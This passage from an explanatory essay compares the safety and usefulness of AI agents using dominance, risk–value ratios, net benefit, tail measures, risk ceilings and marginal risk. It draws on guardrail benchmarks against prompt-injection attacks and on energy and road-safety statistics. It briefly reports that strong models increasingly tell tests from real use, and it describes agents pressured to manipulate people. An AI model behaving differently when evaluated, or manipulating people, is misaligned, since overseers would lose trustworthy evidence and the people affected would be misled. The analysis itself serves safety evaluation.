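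The calculation assumes that harm falls in proportion to the work. Harm wouldn't fall that way if the full agent handled only half the clients but kept access to every client's files, because a single successful attack could still expose all the files. The office would have to divide the access as well as the work. It could also do better than an even split by giving the full agent the clients whose files are least sensitive. A mixture isn't possible when one decision covers everyone, as when a developer has to choose one default setting for all its users.

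### When outcomes are uncertain

So far each option has had one figure for harm, but expected harm is an average, and two options with similar averages can carry very different risks. *Stochastic dominance* compares the whole range of outcomes. One option has it over another on harm if its chance of a loss of at least *x* is never higher, whatever the value of *x*, and is lower for at least one value:

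P(loss with A ≥ *x*) ≤ P(loss with B ≥ *x*) for every *x*

Anyone who prefers smaller losses to larger ones would then choose A on safety grounds, however much or little they fear disasters.

The full agent had a 5% yearly chance of misdirecting an email, which would cost $10,000, and a 0.1% chance of a $2 million leak. Suppose the office could add an outside service that checks every address. This would prevent misdirected emails but slightly raise the chance of a leak, because the service would see every message.

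| Option | Chance of losing at least $10,000 | Chance of losing at least $2 million | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | about 5.1% | 0.10% | $2,500 |
| Full agent with address checks | 0.12% | 0.12% | $2,400 |
| Read-only agent | 0.02% | 0.02% | $400 |

The read-only agent dominates both full agents on harm. The address checks lower the average loss but make the worst outcome more likely, so the full agent with checks doesn't dominate the one without. A weaker test, second-order stochastic dominance, requires only that everyone who dislikes risk would prefer the same agent, which we can check by comparing the expected loss above every possible threshold. The full agent with checks fails this test too, because its expected loss above $1 million is $1,200 a year, compared with $1,000 without checks.

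If the office also counts the value of the work, the read-only agent no longer dominates. The full agent leaves the office $4,000 better off in a year when nothing goes wrong, but it is five times as likely to cause a $2 million leak.

### How common are real trade-offs?

Researchers disagree about how often safety and usefulness conflict, partly because they compare different things.

The models Plaut trained became less helpful as they became safer. This conflict probably doesn't come from the tasks or the scoring, because the safety and helpfulness scores were almost unrelated across individual runs in the training data (R² = 0.01). Training for both goals at once didn't remove the conflict, perhaps partly because there was too little data. Plaut had 10,000 to 13,000 training pairs for each single goal, but the two sets that combined both goals had only about 2,100 and 3,600.

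Some individual results also differ from the average. Plaut trained each model on one AI judge's scores and had a different judge mark the result. When he trained Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, first for helpfulness and then for safety, one version showed a trade-off, gaining 0.88 points for safety but losing 0.86 for helpfulness. With the judges swapped, the same recipe produced a clear improvement, with gains of 0.72 for safety and 0.10 for helpfulness.

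Tallam argues that safety and usefulness don't conflict in the range that matters in practice. A bank won't let an agent move money without controls, so an unrestricted agent is useless to it, however capable the agent is in a test. Controls that make the agent acceptable therefore let it do more work for the bank. But Tallam accepts that an agent would be less useful if it asked for human approval too often.

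Tallam argues this but hasn't measured it. The tests of his own software covered things like the speed and correctness of its permission checks, not how many tasks agents completed or how many companies adopted them. He cites CaMeL's seven-point loss as a sign that the drawback is small, but later tests mostly found larger losses. His argument is strongest for an organisation that would otherwise use no agent. An office that already runs the full agent would still lose something by restricting it.

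Other measurements suggest that whether a safeguard reduces usefulness depends on where it acts. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), aggressively rewriting a model's text to make it safer reduced usefulness by 22.3%, while checking an agent's actions had no measurable effect on the tasks it completed. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) tested agents on civic tasks while pressuring them to manipulate people. Its intervention usually steered them towards legitimate advocacy instead of making them refuse. GPT-5.4's manipulation score fell from 2.1 to 1.3, and in several cases the agents also became more useful.

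A safeguard can also fail on both safety and usefulness. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that forecast the consequences of an action. When the forecast constrained what the agent could do, one model's safety score rose by 5.78 points and its task completion score fell by 4.66, an ordinary trade-off. When the agent only received the forecast as information, it often changed its action without becoming safer. On one benchmark, it changed at least 88% of the actions in question, but safety improved in at most 20% of cases.

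The DreamGuard results cover seven guardrails. In 18 of the 21 possible pairs, one guardrail dominates the other, at least on the raw counts. Compared with no guardrail, though, all seven are trade-offs. An office choosing between safeguards can therefore expect to find some clear winners, but it will usually have to weigh safety against usefulness when deciding whether to have a safeguard at all.

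### How to manufacture a winner

Nobody has to weigh trade-offs when one option is dominant, so sellers have a reason to make their products look dominant. The easiest way is to leave out a measure. For example, if only safety is measured, an agent that refuses every request beats almost any other. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) guards against this by having a second AI judge, which doesn't see the safety verdict, score how much of each task an agent completed.

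Comparisons also often leave out cost. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the UK's Government Analysis Function, uses an invented choice between six options for a crisis response centre. Two of them are dominated on every listed criterion, but the guide says it would be premature to eliminate them, because cost isn't on the list and either might be much cheaper. The table of guardrails above leaves out speed, but adding it would probably help DreamGuard. It averaged 25 milliseconds per check, the fastest of the guardrails that Lin and colleagues timed.

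The opposite trick is to add measures until nearly every option is best at something. A poor option can then stay on the frontier because of a feature nobody needs. Choosing the measures before seeing the results prevents both tricks.

A seller can also choose a favourable test. Lin and colleagues ran guardrails on recorded sessions from four benchmarks. DreamGuard dominated every rival only on SafetyDrift, the benchmark that had also supplied DreamGuard's training data. On AgentDojo, DreamGuard caught 76.9% of unsafe sessions and raised false alarms on 29.4% of safe ones, while AgentDoG-1.5 caught 76.6% and raised false alarms on only 19.6%.

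The choice of judge can reverse a result. One of Plaut's two judges scored GPT-5.1 above GPT-5 mini for both safety and helpfulness. The other judge, GPT-5 mini itself, scored GPT-5 mini higher on both.

The last method is to compare a well-tuned product with a badly tuned rival. Lin and colleagues tried several settings for DreamGuard, but ran its rivals at their published settings or retrained them on the same data as DreamGuard. This is common practice and no reason to suspect bad faith, but a rival three cases behind might catch up with some tuning. Many safeguards have settings that make them stricter or looser, and *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) found that adjusting its own method's settings traded usefulness against safety on all four models tested. A rival that looks dominated at one setting may be on the frontier at another, so a buyer should ask for each product's results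 across its full range of settings.

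## Risk per unit of task value

After an office has dropped the dominated options, it usually still has to choose between a safer one and a more useful one. A common way to compare them is to divide the expected harm of each by its task value:

risk–value ratio = expected harm ÷ task value

The office's full agent has an expected harm of $2,500 a year and saves 300 hours, which is $8.33 of harm per hour saved. The read-only agent has an expected harm of $400 and saves 220 hours, or $1.82 per hour. By this measure, the read-only agent is more than four times as safe.

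People use ratios like this because total harm mostly reflects how much a system is used. An agent that answers a million queries will probably cause more harm than one that answers a hundred, even if it handles each query more carefully. Energy and transport researchers have the same problem, so they divide deaths by electricity generated or distance travelled.

### Deaths per unit of electricity and per kilometre

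Fossil fuels still generate most of the world's electricity, so they would cause many deaths even if they were fairly safe. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* therefore compares deaths per terawatt-hour, which is about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. It counts deaths from air pollution and accidents, including accidents in the supply chain, but not from climate change.

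| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Coal's rate is so far above those of wind, nuclear and solar that errors in the data hardly matter. The coal figure comes from a 2007 study of European power stations, which have good pollution controls, and the worldwide rate may be 93 to 224. The rates for wind, nuclear and solar are too close to rank. Hydropower's rate comes almost entirely from the 1975 failure of China's Banqiao dam, which killed about 171,000 people. Without that disaster, the rate would be 0.04, the same as wind's.

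The usual unit for transport is the passenger-kilometre, or one person travelling one kilometre. The European Union Agency for Railways (2024) puts the risk for EU train passengers between 2012 and 2021 at 0.077 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres. The risk was about three times as high for bus and coach passengers and 30 times as high for people in cars, while flying was about as safe as taking the train. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* gives US death rates for 2023 of 0.003 per 100 million passenger miles by air, 0.53 by car or truck and 30.6 by motorcycle.

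The ranking can depend on which harm is used as the numerator. On American public transport in 2024, buses had fewer deaths per 100 million miles than trains (0.09 against 0.19) but many more injuries (54.3 against 6.4). The ranking of two AI agents could also reverse if one leaked more files and the other sent more emails to the wrong people.

### Choosing what to divide by

Changing the denominator can also reverse a ranking. *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode* (Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw, 2012) studied deaths in England from 2007 to 2009. There were 45 pedestrian deaths per billion kilometres walked and 34 cyclist deaths per billion kilometres cycled, so walking looks more dangerous. But cyclists travel almost three times as fast. At the study's average speeds of 4.2 and 12.2 km/h, the rates work out to about 0.19 deaths per million hours of walking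 and 0.41 per million hours of cycling, which makes cycling look more than twice as dangerous.

Both rankings are correct, but they are useful for different decisions. Someone who has to get to a shop two kilometres away should compare the risks per kilometre, and someone who wants an hour's exercise should compare them per hour.

Evaluators of AI agents must often choose between measuring harm per tool call and harm per finished task. If one agent needs 5 calls to finish a task and another needs 40, the second causes four times as much harm per task even if it causes half as much per call. A developer could also lower an agent's harm per call by splitting the same work into smaller steps. The office should divide harm by the number of billing queries resolved correctly within a day, because dividing by all replies would make an agent that gives wrong answers look safer.

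An average can also be misleading for a particular user. Across all ages, men in England died about ten times as often per kilometre when cycling as when driving. But among men aged 17 to 20, drivers died about five times as often per hour as cyclists. Likewise, a law firm may learn very little from an AI agent's low average if most of the agent's other customers have no confidential files.

### A stricter setting with a worse ratio

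Safeguards reduce both harm and useful work, so adding one can make the ratio of risk to task value better or worse. For example, Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, tested software that checks each tool call against written rules before allowing it. They used five rule sets of increasing strictness, P0 to P4. P0 has no rules, P1 checks that calls are in the right format, and P2 also bans certain tools. P3 adds limits on the number and cost of calls and on how a tool may be used, such as keeping file changes inside the user's workspace. P4 adds approval for risky calls and removes secrets from outputs.

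The researchers replayed recorded sequences of tool calls on simulated tools, without a language model. They turned 20% of the eligible calls into unsafe or invalid ones, such as a command to erase a disk, and also simulated faults such as timeouts. They tested each rule set in 45 runs. The prevention rate is the share of injected unsafe calls that the software blocked. A run succeeded if it finished within its budget without breaking a policy.

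P0, P1 and P2 had the same results on both measures, so the real comparison starts at P2. To get the ratio, we can divide the share of unsafe calls that got through by the share of tasks completed:

| Rule set | Unsafe calls blocked | Tasks completed | Unsafe calls let through per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 0% | 35.6% (16 of 45) | 2.8 |
| P3 | 59.7% | 13.3% (6 of 45) | 3.0 |
| P4 | 68.1% | 6.7% (3 of 45) | 4.8 |

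The last column assumes one attempted unsafe call per run. Any other number, if it were the same for each rule set, would change all three figures by the same factor. P4 lets through the fewest unsafe calls per run but has the worst ratio, because it completes so few tasks.

The relevant figure depends on whether the number of runs or the amount of finished work is fixed. If an office starts exactly 100 runs, about 100 unsafe calls get through with P2, 40 with P3 and 32 with P4, so P4 is the safest. If it instead keeps starting runs until 100 tasks are completed, it needs about 280 runs with P2 and 1,500 with P4. About 280 unsafe calls then get through with P2, 300 with P3 and 480 with P4.

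The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. The injection rate was the same for every rule set, but a strict rule set often ends a run early, before some unsafe calls come up. P3 carried out about half as many calls as P2. If 7% fewer unsafe calls came up under P3, its ratio would be no worse than P2's. P4 would need about 41% fewer to match P2. The gap between P3 and P4 is also only three completed tasks, which could easily be luck (p = 0.25). With two more successes, P4 would have had a better ratio than P3.

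The count gives every unsafe call equal weight, although one might contain a nonsensical time limit and another might wipe a disk. A proper estimate of expected harm would weight each call by its severity.

An office using a real agent might also lose less work than these figures suggest. P3 and P4 blocked only 6.7% of harmless calls, so much of the drop in completed tasks probably came from runs that ended after an unsafe call was blocked or the budget ran out. These runs were replayed recordings, which couldn't adapt to a block. A language model could read the explanation for the block and try another way.

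### Comparing each option with the next

A ratio for each option doesn't tell the office what it would get for giving up a little more usefulness. Health economists have a standard method for this, because they often compare several treatments for the same condition. According to *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*, assessments of new treatments tend to revolve around the *incremental cost-effectiveness ratio*:

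incremental ratio = (cost of the new option − cost of the old) ÷ (effect of the new option − effect of the old)

An evaluator puts the options that aren't dominated in order and compares each with the one before it. For a safeguard, the "cost" is the usefulness lost and the "effect" is the harm avoided. The result is easier to read upside down, as harm avoided per unit of usefulness lost:

| Step, per 100 runs | Extra unsafe calls avoided | Extra tasks lost | Calls avoided per task lost |
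|---|---|---|---|
| P2 to P3 | 59.7 | 22.3 | 2.7 |
| P3 to P4 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| P4 to no agent | 31.9 | 6.7 | 4.8 |

Moving from P2 to P3 avoids 2.7 unsafe calls for each task lost, while moving from P3 to P4 avoids only 1.3. Comparing P4 directly with P2 would hide this difference, because the combined figure is 2.4 and most of the improvement comes from the move to P3. An office willing to lose a task only if that avoids at least two unsafe calls should therefore move from P2 to P3 but not on to P4, at least if it has to use the agent for every job.

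If it can leave some jobs to staff, the last row of the table matters. Returns normally fall with each step, but here the final step, turning the agent off, gives the best return. This is a sign of extended dominance, so a mixture of P2 and no agent should beat P4.

Suppose the office used P2 and gave the agent only 19 of every 100 jobs. The agent would complete about seven tasks, as many as with P4 on all 100 jobs, and let through 19 unsafe calls instead of 32. This works only if harm falls in proportion to use and the people who take on the other 81 jobs don't cause as much harm. The same calculation for P3 gives 37 unsafe calls instead of 40, a difference too small to support a conclusion.

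### Net benefit

The main rival to the ratio is *net benefit*, which subtracts harm instead of dividing by value:

net benefit = task value − (*w* × expected harm)

The weight *w* is the importance of a dollar of harm compared with a dollar of useful work. It is 1 if they count equally and more than 1 if avoiding harm matters more, for instance because the harm falls on clients. With *w* = 1 and an hour worth $50, the two methods choose different agents for the office:

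| | Full agent | Read-only agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task value a year | $15,000 | $11,000 | Full |
| Expected harm a year | $2,500 | $400 | Read-only |
| Harm per $100 of task value | $16.67 | $3.64 | Read-only |
| Net benefit a year | $12,500 | $10,600 | Full |

The two measures rank the agents differently because the ratio doesn't show how large the benefit is. An agent that only sorted the mail might save 10 hours a year, worth $500, and cause $5 of expected harm. Its ratio of $1 of harm per $100 of value would be the best of the three, but the office would gain only $495 net of expected harm. A rule that always required the lowest ratio would lead offices to choose agents that do almost nothing.

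Ratios can also be misleading when the denominator is close to zero. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring how much a model helps people do harm by dividing what they achieve with the model by what they achieve without it. An increase in the success rate from 1% to 5% then scores the same as one from 10% to 50%. If people can't do the task at all without the model, the result is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. A risk–value ratio also becomes infinite when an agent completes no tasks but still carries some risk, whereas the agent's net benefit would be the weighted harm with a minus sign.

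Government economists generally prefer net benefit. The Office of Management and Budget's *Circular A-4* (2023), which guides US agencies on analysing regulations, quotes a 1993 executive order directing them to choose the approach with the largest net benefits unless a statute requires another. *Advice on Guidance*, Blomquist's review of the draft circular, praises its warning against using benefit–cost ratios to measure net benefits. The office withdrew the 2023 version in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

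Net benefit also depends on how often the agent attempts something unsafe, which can matter more than the difference between two safeguards. Suppose that each task in Sigdel and Baral's test is worth $20 and each unsafe call that gets through costs $100. With one unsafe attempt per run, 100 runs give a net loss of about $9,300 with P2 and $3,100 with P4, so P4's strict rules are better, and using no agent is better still. With only one unsafe attempt in 100 runs, P2 gives a net gain of about $610 and P4 about $100. P2 has the better ratio in both cases, so an office that used only the ratio would miss that the right choice depends on how often its agent attempts something unsafe.

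The weakness of net benefit is that someone has to choose the weight. If the office chooses the read-only agent, it gives up $4,000 of work to avoid $2,100 of expected harm, so that agent has the higher net benefit when *w* is above about 1.9. The office might reasonably set *w* at 1 while its clients would set it at 3, and a rule would need one figure for everyone. The ratio needs no weight, so it avoids this disagreement.

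The ratio is also the right measure when total harm is capped in advance and the work can be divided. If an office may accept at most $1,000 of expected harm a year, it will get the most value by taking the jobs with the lowest harm per dollar of value first and continuing until it reaches the limit.

### More use, more harm

A better ratio doesn't guarantee less harm, because people may use the safer system more:

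total harm = harm per task × number of tasks

If a new agent has half the risk per task of the old one but does ten times as many tasks, it causes five times the expected harm. For example, if an office goes from 1,000 tasks a year at $2 of expected harm each to 10,000 tasks at $1 each, its expected harm rises from $2,000 to $10,000 a year.

US road deaths show the same effect. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) reports that between 1975 and 2024 crash deaths fell by 64% per mile travelled but only 44% per person. These figures imply that travel per person rose by about 55%, which offset part of the reduction in deaths per mile.

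A less risky activity can also cause more total harm if it is much more common. Per mile, motorcyclists in the United States in 2023 were more than nine times as likely to be injured as people in cars and trucks. But USAFacts reports that 82,564 people were hurt in motorcycle crashes, compared with about 1.99 million in cars and trucks. A regulator who wanted to prevent as many injuries as possible might therefore start with cars, although a regulator warning people about the riskier way to travel would start with motorcycles.

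More total harm can still be worth accepting. If each task in the office example is worth $20, the extra 9,000 tasks bring $180,000 of value for $8,000 of extra expected harm. This trade-off looks worse if the $8,000 falls on clients who gain little from the extra work.

The effect of extra use also depends on what it replaces. At the European rates, moving a billion passenger-kilometres from cars to trains would add about 0.08 train deaths and prevent about 2.3 car deaths. Similarly, an AI agent that takes over work from a riskier agent, or from staff who make more mistakes, can cause more harm itself while reducing total harm.

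Some harm doesn't grow with use. Most of the expected harm from a leak, for example, comes with the full agent's access to clients' files and is there from the first day. Extra tasks then lower the ratio without making anyone safer. An office could even halve the ratio by giving the agent many easy jobs, so it should estimate the harm that comes with access separately from the harm that comes with each task.

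### Limits per task and limits in total

A limit on harm per task is enough when someone would do the work anyway and the main question is which system should do it. EU law sets safety targets of this kind for railways. The targets are measured in deaths and weighted serious injuries per kilometre trains travel, with separate categories for groups such as passengers, employees and people using level crossings. A railway can therefore run more trains without breaking its target, which makes sense if the extra passengers would otherwise have driven.

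A limit on total harm makes more sense when use can grow quickly without replacing anything riskier, or when the people affected can bear only a limited amount of harm. For example, if a firm's insurance covers $5,000 of losses a year, a low rate of loss per task won't help once there are enough tasks for total losses to exceed that amount. But a limit on only one product can increase harm if customers switch to a more dangerous product once the safer one reaches its limit.

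Many organisations will need both kinds of limit. Suppose the office limits expected harm to $3 per query and $5,000 a year and, for simplicity, that harm rises in proportion to use. An agent with $2.50 of expected harm per query would meet both limits at 1,000 queries a year, but at 3,000 queries its expected harm would be $7,500, above the yearly limit. A badly set up agent that answered only 100 queries a year, with $20 of expected harm each, would exceed the limit per query but stay well within the yearly limit, at $2,000.

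Different people also need to enforce the two limits. An office can check its own agent's harm per query and yearly total, but it can't see what the same agent does elsewhere. If 10,000 offices each had $2,500 of expected harm a year from the same product, each would be within its limits, but the product's total expected harm would be $25 million a year. Only the developer, or a regulator with the developer's figures, could set a limit on that total and tell when the product was nearing it.

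## Rare disasters and harm to people who gain nothing

Expected harm is a good guide when harm happens often enough to measure, but not when a single rare event outweighs everything else. A leak with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year accounts for $2,000 of the full agent's $2,500 in expected annual harm. An office that ran the agent for ten years would have a 99% chance of seeing no leak, and it would then estimate from its own records that the agent causes about $500 of harm a year.

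An average also doesn't show whether anyone could pay for the harm. A sure loss of $2,500 a year has the same expected harm as a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing $2.5 billion. The office can budget for $2,500 a year, but a $2.5 billion loss would bankrupt it. If the office owned $1 million, other people would bear nearly all of that loss. The office's own expected loss would be only $1 a year, so it would have little reason to pay for prevention.

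### What a clean test record can show

If an agent fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, we set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 1,000 trials with no failures, an agent's true failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000. An office that sends the agent 1,000 queries a year might see three failures annually, even though the agent had never failed a test.

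Testing for rarer failures takes far more trials. The full agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak each year, which is about one in a million per query over 1,000 queries. The office would need about three million trials without a leak to rule out a higher rate. Even that many might not be enough, because attackers look for the cases that testers missed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also warns that the strongest models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

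Tests of dangerous abilities are often much smaller. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) includes results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, and the paper's table gives its success rate as below 5%. But ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 56%.

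Anterola and colleagues propose that developers add safeguards once a model's success rate is distinguishable from zero. They would judge this by the lower end of the interval estimate, so that one noisy result doesn't trigger the safeguards. But that end rises above zero as soon as a model succeeds once, so a single lucky run could still trigger them. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend larger studies, with a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

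### Averaging the worst outcomes

A *tail measure* looks only at the worst outcomes. A common one is the average loss in the worst 1% or 5% of cases, known as expected shortfall. For the office's three options, it gives:

| Option | Average of all years | Average of the worst 5% | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | $2,500 | $49,800 | $209,000 |
| Full agent with address checks | $2,400 | $48,000 | $240,000 |
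| Read-only agent | $400 | $8,000 | $40,000 |

The address checks look worthwhile on average over all years and over the worst 5% of years, but harmful on average over the worst 1%. A percentile would be less informative than these averages. The full agent's 99th-percentile annual loss is only $10,000, because leaks are too rare to affect that figure.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* builds a measure of tail risk into the agent. Before each action, its system, TAS, samples 200 possible results, scores the harm of each, and averages roughly the worst 5%, giving the very worst more weight. All steps in a job share one risk budget, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones. If a step would exceed the remaining budget, TAS rejects it and tries another. After several failed attempts, it gives a safe stock answer and stops.

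With GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo, TAS cut successful attacks from 6.78% to 1.36%, while the task score fell only from 76.91% to 76.43%. The guardrail GuardAgent cut successful attacks to 1.41%, but its task score was 50.04%. TAS did less well on another benchmark, where attacks were written directly into the user's request, reducing their success rate from 69.80% to 48.40%. It also used 2.34 times as much computing as an undefended agent. Using a larger budget, or averaging over more than the worst 5% of results, let agents finish more tasks but also let more attacks through.

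When the researchers replaced the tail measure with an ordinary average, the direct attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 77.75% of the time. They take this as evidence that averages miss rare failures. But the attacks succeeded less often with no defence, so something besides the choice of measure probably affected the result.

Sampling is also unlikely to find very rare disasters. An outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance has only an 18% chance of appearing among 200 samples, and a one-in-a-million outcome would almost never appear. TAS is therefore better suited to moderately rare failures, such as an agent following a hidden instruction.

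### When one skill raises both value and harm

Suppose the office lets the full agent search ten years of client files instead of one. The agent now saves 330 hours a year instead of 300, which is worth another $1,500. But a leak would expose ten times as many files and might cost $20 million instead of $2 million. If the chance of a leak stays the same, expected harm rises by $18,000.

A more capable agent may also be harder to trick. If a newer model cut the chance of a leak to one in ten thousand, the expected harm from leaks would return to $2,000, even though the worst outcome would be ten times as large as before.

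Cyber skills have the same double effect. Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from them with a model that multiplies three quantities for each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success

They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, then add up the differences. To compare ways of releasing a model, they multiply the total by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers and lower if access is restricted. It can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

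Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at some fraud, 2% succeed, and each success costs $50,000, for a total of $10 million. With a new model, they make 12,000 attempts and 3% succeed, for a total of $18 million. Public access would add $8 million of expected harm, and restricted access with an exposure factor of 0.1 would add $800,000.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year of harm from cyberattacks. They use $1 billion as a reference point, taken from the definition of catastrophic risk in SB-53, a California law. Restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below that amount.

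These figures depend on some very uncertain inputs. The estimate starts from about $500 billion a year of cybercrime without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The low end of that interval would give a result of about $14 billion, and the high end about $136 billion. The exposure factors are the researchers' assumptions and do not include any benefit to defenders. If better defences prevented 75% of the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. All of these totals are far above $1 billion, so the conclusion about public access is fairly robust, but the conclusion about restricted access is much less certain.

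The model is also poorly suited to rare disasters. About 73% of the estimated harm comes from common attacks, most of them small, but the $1 billion in the California law refers to a single incident. A regulator worried about one enormous attack would need a separate estimate of its probability. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues don't propose a usable threshold, because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that nobody can check the estimates against past cases.

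### Harm to users and harm to outsiders

A total also hides who gains and who loses. Suppose the office's clients bear three-quarters of the cost of any leak, and the office bears the rest along with the cost of misdirected emails. Choosing the full agent over the read-only one then has these yearly effects:

| | Office | Clients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the extra work | +$4,000 | $0 | +$4,000 |
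| Extra expected harm | −$900 | −$1,200 | −$2,100 |
| Net effect | +$3,100 | −$1,200 | +$1,900 |

The office could cut its fees by $1,200 a year, which would leave clients no worse off on average and the office still $1,900 ahead. Without the cut, the office gains while its clients are worse off on average. Clients can take their business elsewhere if the office tells them about the agent, but people named in their files, such as employees or patients, may never learn that it exists.

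People seem to accept more risk when they choose it. In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much more by comparing accident statistics with estimates of what people gained from various activities. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote two of his main results. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones, and the acceptable risk seemed to grow with the cube of the benefit.

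Otway and Cohen couldn't reproduce either result from Starr's data. For voluntary activities, they found that acceptable risk rose with about the 1.8 power of benefit instead of the third power. The involuntary group had only four data points, and Starr had assigned no benefit to one of them, natural hazards. The other three suggested roughly a sixth power. Doubling the benefit therefore raises the acceptable risk about 3.5-fold on the voluntary curve and 64-fold on the involuntary curve, compared with eightfold under Starr's rule. The two curves also cross, so no single ratio such as 1,000 can describe the gap between them.

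The estimates of benefit were no firmer. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control mattered, and they noted that Starr had added caveats that others often dropped. A rule for AI could reasonably give more weight to harm to outsiders, but it can't base the size of that weight on Starr's work. Past behaviour is in any case a doubtful guide to what risks people should have to accept, because they may not have known the risks.

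### A ceiling before any comparison

Even when harm to outsiders gets extra weight, a large enough benefit can still justify any risk to them. An *absolute ceiling* is a level of risk above which no benefit can justify an option. An evaluator first drops every option above the ceiling, then compares the rest. British safety law has an upper limit like this. If the office allowed at most a one-in-2,000 yearly chance of a major leak, it would have to drop the full agent even if that agent saved $1 million a year. It could still consider the read-only agent, which has a one-in-5,000 chance.

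One reason for a ceiling is that a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another who dies. A ceiling also protects the decision from bad estimates. Developers have a reason to exaggerate benefits, and nobody can measure the chance of a disaster precisely enough to weigh it against those benefits. Small risks also accumulate when people take them repeatedly. A 1% yearly chance of catastrophe grows to about 39% over 50 years, and people may not be able to learn from the first catastrophe.

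The main objection to a ceiling is that it can prevent enormous benefits. Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives a year by speeding up drug development, but had a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster that killed a million people. The model would save 10,000 lives a year and cause 10 expected deaths, but a ceiling of one in a million would forbid it. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that data-driven regulation is impossible without assessing both costs and benefits. *Risk within reason* argues that society often gives too much weight to unlikely but vivid risks and to the risks of new technologies. It also says that extravagant precautions are likely when the people at risk don't share the cost of reducing the risk.

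Defenders of a ceiling can reply that the example assumes a chance of disaster that nobody knows. If the chance were one in 100, the expected deaths would equal the lives saved, and even a hundred years without a disaster couldn't rule that out. A ceiling also applies to a particular configuration of a system, so it needn't stop the drug research. Vetted scientists might get most of the benefit from a version that the public can't use.

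This reply is good but incomplete. If a pandemic were already spreading and the model could help stop it, refusing to use the model might also carry a risk above the ceiling. The ceiling would then exclude every option, and someone would still have to weigh them against each other. A ceiling therefore makes the most sense for catastrophic harm to outsiders when there is a safer way to get most of the benefit, and little sense for routine harm that an office can measure and pay for.

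A ceiling also needs a number, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* asks companies that consider the chance of catastrophe acceptably low to publish their estimates for others to criticise. Some commitments have also become more flexible. *Silent Revision* (2026) quotes a framework that once ruled out external release of any model found to be high-risk. A later version allows release if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate, so the limit is only as reliable as the estimate of what the safeguards achieve.

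### Counting only the added risk

There is a strong argument for counting only *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds to what would exist without it. A filter that blocks instructions an attacker can get just as easily from another model makes the system less useful and protects nobody. A new system may also replace a riskier one. *Redistributing Risk* (Regulation, 1985) gives the example of new power plants that displace older, dirtier ones.

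Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that added risk is also easier to measure than total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing added risk as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

The tools already available include competitors' models, which creates a problem. Google DeepMind reasons in its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that a release probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Once DeepMind has released its model, a competitor can cite that model in the same way. According to Williams and colleagues, at least six developers, including Anthropic, had frameworks by October 2025 that referred to competitors' models in assessing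 risk.

Suppose AI brings a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of some disaster, and each new model increases the current risk by a tenth. No single release looks alarming, but after 50 releases the yearly chance is about 1.2%, or 117 times the original. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to this kind of exponential growth. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer can make any increase look acceptable by dividing it into smaller steps.

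A reader's reply to the post describes three developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The total risk is about 89%, but without any one of the developers the risk would still be about 86%. Each can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points. These additions total about nine points, so if developers are held responsible only for the risk they add, no one is responsible for the remaining 80 points or so.

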